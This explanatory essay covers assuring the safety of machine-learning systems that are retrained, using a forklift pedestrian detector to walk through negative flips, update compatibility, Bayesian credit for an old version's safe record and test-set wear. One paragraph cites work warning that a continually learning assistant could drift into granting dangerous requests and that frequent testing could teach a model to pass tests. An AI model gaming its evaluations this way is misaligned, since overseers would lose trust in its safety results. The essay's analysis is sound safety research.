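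The paper applies the method to a simulated vehicle that must reach its destination on at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The vehicle reached its destination in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 tests and 60.8% of the verification team's 500 random tests. In another 250 tests, which the verification team started close to an obstacle, it reached its destination only 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so the paper recommends returning to stage 3.

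The independent plan exposed a weakness that random tests had missed, but the passes were weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 tests, a result of 60.2% gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 57%. The average time in unsafe zones was under 20 steps in the random tests, but individual trips may still have exceeded the limit. AMLAS-RL also doesn't cover learning in service. In the example, all the training is done in simulation, though the paper allows for some further training on the physical vehicle.

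A similar problem could affect general-purpose AI models such as chatbots and coding assistants. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current evaluations assume that a model stays the same after testing. If a coding assistant learned from its users, it might gradually stop refusing dangerous requests, because most people who objected to a refusal had good reasons for asking. The article proposes limits on how far a model may drift before re-evaluation, logs of what it has learned, a separation between stable and learning components, and continuous certification. It warns that frequent testing could teach the model to pass the tests. As of January 2026, it said, continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

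### A good process can still produce a bad version

Safety engineers have reasons to distrust safety arguments based on process. Habli describes how many industries have shifted from following a prescribed process towards arguing that the product is safe, and lists the 1988 Piper Alpha oil-platform disaster as one cause. The slides also quote the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". A maker could have perfect records of its data, training and approvals and still install a detector that misses people who are kneeling.

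Lee and colleagues include an argument of this kind in their list of argument types. In it, a system is acceptable because it follows a safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. The conclusion follows, but the second premise would be very hard to establish for nightly retraining. Even 100 successful replays would be consistent with eleven unsafe versions a year.

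Defenders of process assurance can reply that the maker doesn't need every version to be safe if it exposes few people to each new one and withdraws the bad ones quickly. Suppose an unsafe detector misses 10% of pedestrians instead of 2%, and one miss in 10,000 leads to an injury. If the maker installs it on all twenty trucks and takes three days to notice, the trucks meet 30,000 people and miss 2,400 more than they should. If one unsafe version a year passes the acceptance test, this causes about one extra injury every four years. Starting with two trucks would reduce that to about one every 42 years.

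This reply works for the forklift because a miss is usually harmless. The detector can miss hundreds of people before anyone is hurt, so the maker has a chance to notice the misses and roll back if its monitors are quick enough. The reply is much weaker for systems whose first failure can kill someone.

Suppose the maker also used the detector to check that nobody was under a raised load before the truck lowered it. People seldom stand there, so two trucks might run a faulty version for weeks without a warning, and the first miss could crush someone. Starting with two trucks would make this less likely on any given day, and rollback would protect the next person, but neither would protect the first person the detector missed. For this check, the truck would need an independent sensor that stops the load, or a detector that engineers had fully assessed before anyone walked beneath a load.

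## Can the effect of an update be confined?

Assurance can be carried over from one version to the next only if engineers can tell where an update's effects stop. Engineers who assure every version afresh assume that they can't, so they have to test everything again. To help decide which assumption is closer to the truth, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count the cases where the new one does worse. Researchers have done this mostly for image classifiers. Ordinary updates nearly always cause some new errors, and the methods for preventing these errors seldom prevent them all.

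### Counting the new errors

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test inputs that the model got right before the update and wrong after it.

Suppose the forklift's detector improves from 98.0% to 98.5%. If the old version also missed everyone whom the new one misses, the negative flip rate is zero. If it found all of them, the rate is 1.5%, and the truck now misses seven or eight people a day whom it used to find. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because

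new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate,

where a positive flip is an old mistake that the new version corrects. The improvement of 0.5 points could be 0.5 − 0 or 2.0 − 1.5. To find out which, the maker has to compare the two versions picture by picture, so it must keep the old version or a record of its answers.

Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate, which compares the flips with the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

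relative rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − old error rate) × new error rate).

If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the forklift's negative flip rate would be 0.98 × 0.015, or 1.47%. A relative rate well below 100% means the new version mostly repeats the old one's mistakes.

### How many flips an ordinary update causes

Yan and colleagues trained the same small network, ResNet-18, twice on the same photographs. The two versions had almost identical error rates, 30.2% and 30.3%, but the first got 6.4% of the test pictures right that the second got wrong. That is about 30% of the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. The data and the network hadn't changed, so these new errors came from the randomness of training. This makes it hard to trace the effects of an update from a list of changes.

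In another test, the old version learned from half the photographs of each class and the new one from all of them. Training the new version from scratch reduced the error rate from 28.6% to 23.7%, with a negative flip rate of 4.0%. Starting from the old version's parameters gave a lower flip rate, 3.3%, but a higher error rate, 24.9%, than training from scratch. By the formula above, the relative flip rates were about 24% from scratch and 18% from the old parameters.

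If relative rates of 18% to 30% also applied to the forklift, a detector that improved from 98.0% to 98.5% would miss one or two people a day whom the old version would have found. This estimate is rough because the rates come from classifiers that made far more errors, but it suggests that both zero and the worst case of seven or eight are unlikely.

Adding new classes causes more flips. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an old version on 500 classes of photographs and a new one on 1,000. The update flipped 9.2% of the test pictures from the original 500 classes from right to wrong, and the error rate on those classes rose from 25.6% to 28.4%. Missing data was not the cause, because the new version had also trained on all the old pictures. This update is harder than teaching a pedestrian detector about new jackets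 because doubling the number of possible answers creates more ways to be wrong.

Flips in one component's outputs can matter less than a change in how it encodes information for the next component. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested this on a simulated car. One learned network turned camera and laser data into a compact internal description of the scene, and another used that description to drive. They retrained the first network from a new random start and left the second unchanged. The old and new perception networks mapped the scene almost equally well, scoring 0.593 and 0.586, but the car's driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100, and it completed only 54% of its route on average. The new network encoded the same scenes differently, and the driving network had never learned that encoding.

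Li and colleagues repaired the problem by putting a small trainable layer between the two networks to translate the new code into the old one, which returned the driving score to 98.5. When the update also changed the number and position of the cameras, the score was 15.3 without the layer and 91.2 with it. The test used only one kind of traffic situation, a right turn into dense traffic, and an average driving score can hide flips just as accuracy can. The forklift's detector has an advantage because it passes on boxes around people, which mean the same thing in every version. Even so, the car clearly shows that an update can ruin the driving without changing any parameter of the driving network.

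An update can also do damage that doesn't show up in a count of wrong answers. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates (2024)* describes "robustness negative flips", where the old version withstood small, deliberate changes to an input and the new one doesn't. Both versions may still classify the unchanged input correctly. Updates can change calibration too, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose 90% of the old detector's reports with a confidence of 0.9 were correct, but only 80% of the new one's are. For a truck that brakes at a confidence of 0.9, the share of false alarms among those reports doubles from 10% to 20% with the same threshold.

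### Ways to confine an update

*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval (2026)* divides research on compatible updates by whether it tries to preserve the parameters, the internal representations or the final decisions. People on the warehouse floor depend on the decisions, but parameters are much easier to keep fixed. The table shows what the main methods guarantee.

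| Method | What stays exactly the same | What usually stays similar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze most layers | The features those layers extract from a given picture | Most answers | Less room to learn |
| Add an adapter, a small trainable module, to a fixed network | The original network, which the maker can restore by removing the adapter | Most answers while the adapter is in use | Less room to learn and some extra computing |
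| Train a separate module for each task | Each old module's answers | The choice of module for a given picture | Storage for every module, and tests of the part that chooses |
| Replay old data during training | Nothing | Average accuracy in old conditions | Storing the old data and training on it again |
| Penalise negative flips during training | Nothing | Most of the old version's correct answers | Often some accuracy, and sometimes a second model to train |
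| Keep running the old version beside the new one | Every detection the old version makes, if the truck responds to either | The number of unnecessary stops | About twice the computing, and both versions' false alarms |

Freezing layers guarantees that they extract exactly the same features after an update, but this matters little by itself because the model's predictions can still change. Ricci and colleagues took a large pretrained image network and trained only its last layer, first for the old classes and then for old and new together. Although the features were identical before and after the update, the predictions for 7.1% of the test pictures from the old classes flipped. What happened to the kneeling worker in the earlier two-feature example can therefore also happen in a large network.

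Changing even fewer parameters doesn't solve the problem. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at Fujitsu to correct a car-image classifier intended for security uses. Their software looked for weights that strongly affected the model's output on images it got wrong but not on those it got right. It then searched for new values for those weights, which numbered between 16 and 309 in the reported settings. They ran each of 66 settings ten times.

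Nakagawa and colleagues could keep overall accuracy from falling on pictures of partly hidden cars, but they couldn't avoid making some correct answers wrong. For pictures of the fronts and backs of cars, they found repairs that caused no new errors, though the gain in accuracy was small. When they required no new errors on either the training or the test pictures, the software typically corrected at most one picture, and some settings barely changed the weights. The smallest change wasn't the safest either. In one comparison of changing 16, 32, 53 and 76 weights, changing 32 caused the fewest new errors. They also warn that a repair can only be checked on known data, so even a perfect result wouldn't guarantee that the model makes no new errors on other pictures.

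Adapters have the same weakness as frozen layers, since an adapter can alter the answer for any picture that passes through it. Their main benefit is that the old version is easy to restore. Separate modules confine updates better, because training the night-shift module can't change the day-shift module's answers. But something has to choose between the modules, as the manager network does in the US Navy's prototype. If the chooser picks the wrong module for 1% of the people the truck meets, five people a day depend on a detector that wasn't trained for their conditions. Retraining the chooser could also cause flips in the conditions handled by every module at once.

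Replay protects average performance better than training on new data alone, but it doesn't eliminate flips. They remained in the experiments above even though Ricci and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both gave their new versions all the old training data, which is the most complete form of replay. Even two versions trained on identical data disagreed. The forklift's maker should still keep its pictures of people in orange vests, but training on them doesn't establish that the new detector still finds everyone in orange.

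Penalties act on the decisions directly. Focal distillation, a method by Yan and colleagues, adds a penalty during training when the new version's output departs from the old one's. The best setting made this penalty six times as heavy for pictures that the old version had classified correctly. When they trained ResNet-18 twice on the same data, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose by less than 0.2 points. When the penalty was 21 times as heavy for those pictures, the flip rate rose to 6.9% and the error rate to nearly 34%.

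Yan and colleagues reached a lower flip rate, 1.7%, by making each version, old and new, a group of 16 networks whose outputs are averaged. Averaging lowers the rate because it removes some of the randomness of individual training runs, but it needs 16 times the computing, and few forklifts have that much spare capacity.

Ricci and colleagues focused on the margin by which the right class beats its nearest rival. During training only, they added a bonus to the new classes' scores, so the network had to learn the old classes more thoroughly for those classes to outscore the new ones. The network also learned from both the old version and a second new model trained without restrictions, so that it still learned the new classes well. In the 1,000-class test, this cut the flip rate from 9.2% to 6.1% with no loss of overall accuracy. A variant reached 6.0%, but its overall error rate was 1.2 percentage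 points higher. When only the last layer was trained, the method cut the flip rate from 7.1% to 3.3%. These reductions are useful, but an assurance argument would still have to account for the remaining flips.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation (2023)* takes a simpler approach and blends the old and new parameters. Using only the old parameters gives the old version, with no flips and no improvement, and using only the new ones gives the new version. Any blend in between is a new model with its own behaviour, so the maker still has to test it.

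The strongest guarantee comes from keeping the old version. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers (2026)* describes a line of research in which the old model runs alongside the new one, and the system chooses between or combines their answers for each input. When a detector's misses are much worse than its false alarms, the truck can respond if either version reports a person. The pair then detects everyone the old version would have detected, whatever the new version has learned. With the figures above, the pair would miss at most 1.5% of pedestrians, and fewer if the two versions missed different people.

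However, the rule keeps all of the old version's false alarms. If each version causes ten unnecessary stops a day, the pair may cause twenty. After the next retraining, the maker must either run three detectors or give up the guarantee for anyone whom only one of the first two could detect. The rule also doesn't work for a model that must pick one of several actions, such as turning left or right, because the system can't follow both versions when they disagree.

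### Can engineers predict where the flips will be?

Even if nobody can prevent all the flips, knowing where they will occur would let the maker concentrate its testing there and keep its old test results for the rest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares possible warning signs in six updates of open language models, such as the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Software can compute these signals while the models run. They include the new model's confidence and how differently the two versions rated the same answer.

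No signal worked best on every type of task. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while measures of the difference between versions helped more often with hard mathematics and programming. Combining several signals seldom improved on the best one. The flips partly overlapped with the questions that were hardest for the old version on multiple-choice tasks, but much less so in programming.

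The results also depended on knowing which answers the old version got right, which a maker often doesn't know. On one multiple-choice test, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers looked only at questions the old version had answered correctly. Without that filter, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A forklift in service has no labels showing which pedestrians the old detector got right, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

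Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old version. In one case this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 problems. In two other cases they highlight, it caught some flips but gave no clear net gain, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so even these figures are optimistic.

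These language models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to pedestrian detectors. But Yan and colleagues found something similar for images. Flips were more common where a group of models was uncertain, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate the images that flipped from the rest. A maker can reasonably use such signals to choose extra tests, but they are too weak to justify leaving tests out.

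### When a better version misleads its users

A system's safety can also depend on what people have learned about its mistakes. Suppose the old detector misses ten people a day, all of them beside a badly lit loading door. The staff know this and wait there until the truck has passed. The new detector misses only seven, but in aisles where nobody has needed to watch for the truck. If people get out of the way 99% of the time when they are on guard and 90% of the time when they aren't, dangerous encounters rise from 0.1 to 0.7 a day, even though the new detector misses fewer people.

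In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from using the old version. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalizing new errors during retraining, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) reports that in this research the performance of people and models working together dropped sharply after updates, then recovered as users learned how the new version behaved. If the warehouse staff took three weeks to learn each new version and the maker retrained the detector monthly, the staff would understand it for only about one week in four.

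Explaining the change might shorten this period, but Hatherley argues that users often can't find out why an output has changed, a problem he calls update opacity. In his example, a doctor accepts a diagnostic system's diagnosis of one patient. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because adding training data can make a model less accurate overall or for some groups of patients. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for identical patients on the same day if their copies of the system learned from different local data.

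Hatherley considers explanations that compare the two versions, reports that developers keep up to date throughout a system's life, and updates designed to be compatible. He thinks each has significant limitations or risks. The doctor needs to know what has changed, so an explanation of the new version alone doesn't solve the problem.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) develop the idea by asking which changes to disclose, when and to whom. They give three reasons users may lack information about a change: nobody recorded it, users can't reach it in time, or it is too technical or too long for them to use. A clinician in an emergency can't read release notes, and announcing every change would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose setting a threshold for each group of users and telling them only about changes in the system's behaviour that exceed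 it.

This is sensible, but the forklift's maker should set the threshold for negative flips in each situation rather than for the overall detection rate. The notice could then give staff a warning they can act on, such as "the truck may no longer detect you if you kneel", instead of a new accuracy figure.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence favours retesting everything the new version does. Engineers can confine an update to chosen parameters, but this doesn't confine its effect on behaviour, and neither the list of changes nor the models' confidence reliably shows where the flips are. There are three narrow exceptions: an old version that keeps running and can always stop the truck, an old module that receives the right inputs, and a property that holds throughout a certified region of parameters. Still, the low relative flip rates show that versions have a lot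 in common. Assuming that an update may have changed anything is prudent when testing, but it greatly overstates how much usually changes.

These studies measured photographs of everyday objects, simulated driving and language tasks, and mostly compared versions that differed more than successive monthly releases of one product would. A maker with several years of releases could provide much better evidence. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer a useful template in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*. They studied small programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot, and asked which were still worth using after a switch to a larger model. They decided whether to keep or suspend each program before opening the final test, so the results couldn't influence their decisions. But no program clearly changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse, so the experiment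 couldn't test the most important case.

The forklift's maker could extend the blind test suggested for transfer assurance, in which engineers judge which evidence to keep after past updates without seeing the results. The engineers would divide the warehouse's conditions into, say, 20 groups, such as kneeling people, people carrying ladders and people behind plastic wrap, and mark the groups they expected each update to leave unaffected. An independent team would run the versions from before and after each update on pictures the developers had never seen. With 3,000 pictures in a group and no flips, the maker could be 95% confident that the negative flip rate there was below 0.1%. The 20 groups would need 60,000 labelled pictures, and some would have to be staged because few warehouses have 3,000 photographs of people kneeling.

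For this experiment, the maker would also need to train each new version a second time from a different random start. If the two copies differ from each other as much as they differ from the old version, most of the flips come from chance, and no analysis of the new data could have predicted them. The maker would also need to spoil some of the updates deliberately, for example by mislabelling people in one kind of clothing, to test the engineers' predictions on at least a few harmful changes.

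If the groups marked as unaffected had almost no flips, even after the spoiled updates, the maker would have good grounds for keeping old test results for such groups. If they had about as many flips as the rest, the maker would have to repeat every behavioural test after each retraining. The maker should run the comparison separately for training from scratch, training from the old parameters and training with a penalty for flips, because the results may well differ.

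## How much does evidence about the old version count for the new one?

Even if an update changes little, engineers have to decide how far the old version's safe record supports the new version. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They find this too strict, because a small change seldom makes a system radically less reliable. But a company that adds up its vehicles' miles under every version of the software makes the opposite mistake by giving every old mile full credit. Statisticians have worked out how to give partial credit, provided engineers can justify believing that the update did no harm.

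### Starting again from zero

Suppose the forklift fails when it comes closer to a person than its safety rules allow. This has to be much rarer than a missed detection, and the maker wants to claim that it happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. If the true rate were p, and encounters were independent, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the maker needs a run so long that a truck with a failure rate of p would complete it no more than 5% of the time. With p = 1/10,000, that gives

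n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 encounters. A handy approximation is 3/p. If the truck fails once along the way, the number rises to about 47,400.

A truck that encounters 500 pedestrians a day needs 60 days to reach 30,000 encounters. If the maker retrains the detector every month and resets the count each time, the count never gets past 15,000, which supports the claim with only 78% confidence. Twenty trucks running the same version would reach 30,000 in three days, but they would need 300 days to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

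Driverless cars have a much harder target. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), but it must have changed its software many times over that distance. If every change reset the count, the current version would have only a fraction of those miles as evidence.

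The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that failures in different encounters are independent. Failures can cluster, for example when dust covers a camera for a whole shift. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

### Credit for a version that is probably better

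*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies a new system that engineers believe is no worse than the one it replaces, such as a new shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. The paper uses Bayesian inference, which starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates and revises them as evidence comes in.

An assessor can seldom justify a probability for every possible pair of old and new failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask for only two beliefs in their simplest realistic case:

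- The old system's failure rate is probably at or below some limit.
- The new system's failure rate is probably no higher than the old one's.

Many different sets of starting probabilities fit these two beliefs. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, finds the set that gives the worst result for the new system. If that result is acceptable, nobody has to agree on which set is right.

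In one of their cases, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. At least 89% of the probability must then satisfy both beliefs. Before any tests, the worst assumption about the other 11% is that the new system always fails, so its expected failure rate is

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111.

A single success rules out a system that always fails. After ten successes, the worst remaining assumption is that the initial 11% probability was for a system that fails on 9.6% of demands. Such a system would pass all ten tests only 37% of the time, so the successes make it less likely and reduce the expected failure rate to about 0.5%. The table shows how this result depends on the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

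| Successful tests of the new system | 90% confident | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

Doubt about the improvement matters a lot at first, but 1,000 successful tests almost remove its effect. The result can't fall below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor hasn't said how likely the old system was to be better than that.

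If the assessor can describe the old system's likely failure rates in full, the lowest expected failure rate that testing can establish for the new system depends on how much the assessor doubts that it is an improvement. In one example, the old system's expected rate is about 1 in 1,000. With 90% confidence in the improvement, no amount of testing can bring the new system's expected rate below about 1 in 9,500. With 99% confidence, the limit is about 1 in 99,000. The limit disappears if the old system might have had no faults at all, but that is plausible only for simple software, not for a pedestrian detector.

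An assessor who is only 90% sure that the new system is an improvement may do better to ignore the old system and test the new one. At that level of confidence, Littlewood and colleagues needed 100,000 successful tests to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800, while a calculation that ignored the old system needed 40,394. When the improvement was certain, they needed 100,000 tests to support a rate of about 1 in 38,000, compared with 175,000 if the old system was ignored. The comparison is rough because their method gives an expected rate, while the calculation that ignores the old system gives a limit with 99% confidence.

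They also warn against the shortcut of using engineers' beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose engineers thought the old forklift was equally likely to fail in 1 in 100 encounters or 1 in 10,000. With the shortcut, 500 safe encounters would bring the new version's expected failure rate down to about 1 in 6,000, because a 1-in-100 truck would almost never get that far. But the update might have turned a 1-in-100 truck into a 1-in-500 truck and left a 1-in-10,000 truck unchanged. A 1-in-500 truck completes 500 safe encounters more than a third of the time, so the test is less likely to expose it, and the correct expected rate would be about 1 in 1,600.

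### When a longer safe record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues applied the method to a driverless vehicle moving to a city where conditions are probably no worse. More safe miles in the old city at first reduced the number needed in the new one, but beyond a certain point they increased it. In a related calculation for a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, confidence peaked after roughly 500 million failure-free runs of the old version and then declined.

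The cause is an imprecise belief. An assessor who is 95% sure that an update did no harm leaves a 5% chance that it did, but hasn't said whether that chance depends on how safe the old version was. The most cautious reading is that the update did harm exactly when the old version was extremely safe. A longer safe record makes it more likely that the old version was extremely safe, so under this reading it also raises the probability that the update did harm.

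Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this problem with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be equally confident that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate was. Safe operation of the old version then never counts against the new one, but the credit has a limit. As the old version's failure-free record grows, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

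φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Here φ is the confidence in the improvement, n is the number of failure-free encounters with the new version, p is the failure rate the maker wants to rule out, and ε is a lower rate the engineers were aiming for. For the forklift, p is 1/10,000. Suppose ε is 1/100,000, and the engineers are less confident that they achieved it than they are in the improvement. The table shows what the new version needs for 95% confidence, even if the old version has an unlimited safe record.

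| Confidence that the update did no harm | New failure-free encounters | Days for one truck |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 66 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 35 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 17 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

With 90% confidence, a maker who retrains monthly can support the claim about halfway through each version's life, but with 80%, the next version arrives before the maker can support it. The last row should worry an assessor because the maker needs no experience with the new version, so the claim depends entirely on whether the 95% was right. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that this is theoretically possible.

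### Can a maker justify the belief?

Unconditional improvement is easiest to justify when engineers add an independent safety device and change nothing else. If a forklift gets a second scanner that can only make it stop, the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Some doubt remains, because the scanner could interfere with the brakes.

Retraining offers no such guarantee. Ordinary updates nearly always cause some negative flips, and a maker may retrain to reduce false alarms instead of misses. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a vehicle may change to perform better without becoming safer. The belief also has to be about the whole truck. Littlewood and colleagues note that a replacement component can meet its specification more reliably and still make the system less reliable, if the specification was wrong about what the system needed.

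Salako and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. A maker would need 59 past updates, none of which reduced reliability, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its updates do. With monthly retraining, that takes almost five years. The maker would also have to measure how each update affected the truck's failure rate, which it was hoping to avoid.

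Evidence about an old version also counts for less after each update. If each update has a 90% chance of doing no harm, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row do no harm is only about 35%. A perfect safety record for version 1 is therefore weak evidence that version 11 is safe.

Later work extends these methods but still requires such a belief. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) adds the possibility that a system has no faults. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) deals with the period before a maker has enough evidence. It proposes starting with limited operation and extending it as safe experience builds up, so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage. The forklift's maker could restart this process after each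 update, beginning with two trucks and adding the other eighteen later.

In the latest example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (August 2026) consider a vehicle that has operated safely in winter and must now operate in summer with the same software. In their invented figures, difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, which they use to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. They leave the case where software and conditions change together for future work. The forklift's maker usually faces that case, because it retrains the model when new clothing appears in the warehouse.

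### How small losses add up

A maker could test whether each new detector is about as good as the last instead of estimating the truck's failure rate. If it accepts any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the one before, ten approvals could lower detection from 98% to 88%, and the truck would miss 60 people a day instead of ten.

Feng and colleagues studied this problem, called bio-creep, in simulated medical tests. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients found) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Each change looked like a reasonable trade, but together they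 made the test worse on both measures.

In other simulations, the proposals went through long periods of getting better and worse, or came from an honest maker who retrained on a growing dataset. The first two columns of the table show the sensitivity of the last approved version, and the third shows the average sensitivity over the whole run.

| Approval policy | Steadily worse proposals | Better and worse spells | Retraining on more data |
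|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each proposal with the version in use allowed the slow decline. Always comparing with the original prevented it, but did badly when the test had first improved, because later versions could lose most of that improvement and still beat the original. The policy in the last row did well in both cases. For its change plans, FDA asks for comparisons with both the original and the previous version. This gives much of the same protection, but a maker could still gradually lose an improvement made several versions ago.

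The error budget limits the risk that, over many tests, a bad version will pass by luck. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this budget, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. A variant of the policy gives the maker extra budget for proving that a version is better than its predecessors.

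A strict error budget requires more test data. Suppose the forklift's new detector really finds 98.5% of pedestrians, and the maker wants an 80% chance of showing that it finds at least 98%. If the maker accepts a 5% chance of passing a detector that falls short of 98%, the test needs about 4,400 pedestrians. If the maker splits that 5% evenly among twelve tests in a year, each test needs about 8,900.

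The budget also delays good updates, as the last column shows. When the maker was honestly retraining on more data, approving everything gave by far the best average, although the policies that tested each version had nearly caught up by the end. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their error-budget policies can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

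None of this works well if conditions change so much that the better version today is the worse one tomorrow. In a simulation of such changes, the policy with the error budget averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The policy had approved versions that looked better only at the time of the test.

### Why a test set wears out

Feng and colleagues could guarantee their error rates because they tested each proposal on data collected after the maker had submitted it. A maker who tests every new version on the same pictures loses this guarantee, even if nobody cheats.

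Suppose the forklift's maker trains 20 detectors, each with a true detection rate of 97.8% of pedestrians, which is below the requirement. On a test of 5,000 people, luck shifts each score by about 0.2 points. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 98.2% on average, and the maker will install it. On new pictures, it would find only about 97.8%. Related mistakes would make this overestimate smaller but wouldn't remove it.

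Developers make this worse when they study the test failures. If they see that the detector missed a man behind a blue pallet and train the next version on similar pictures, the score rises by more than the detector has improved. Reusing the test also preserves any gap in it. If none of the 5,000 people in the test is on a ladder, passing it every month for a year provides no more evidence that the detector can find people on ladders than passing it once.

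Testing each version on new pictures solves most of this problem. Shadow mode can supply plenty of pictures, but people still have to label them. If the maker can't afford a new set each month, it can keep the pictures secret and tell the developers only whether a version passed. The developers then learn about the pictures more slowly, but they still learn something when they use the result to choose a version. Feng and colleagues mention more formal methods for judging repeated entries on the same data in machine learning competitions, but note that these can't evaluate a change that adds a new kind of input, such as a second camera.

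### Putting the assumptions to the test

Claims that a new system is no worse than an old one are common in regulation. Littlewood and colleagues cite the FDA's "substantial equivalence" for new medical devices and a French railway rule that a change must leave safety "at least equivalent". They knew of no case where anyone had quantified their confidence in such a claim. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much the old system's record should count for the new one, and engineers may unknowingly treat the claim as certain.

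A maker with several years of releases could use them to check how much credit to give evidence about old versions. For each past release, its engineers would use only the information available on installation day to calculate a failure rate that the new version should stay below with 95% confidence. They would then compare this limit with the version's actual failure rate. If the true rate exceeded the limit in much more than 5% of releases, they were giving the old versions too much credit. Injuries are too rare for this comparison, so the maker would have to count more frequent events, such as near misses.

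The records need more than a count of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log which doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They describe a log that also records the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data from each decision. Someone still has to judge whether each decision was right, which is difficult after the vehicle has braked, because if the forklift stops and nobody gets hurt, the stop may have been unnecessary or may have prevented an injury.

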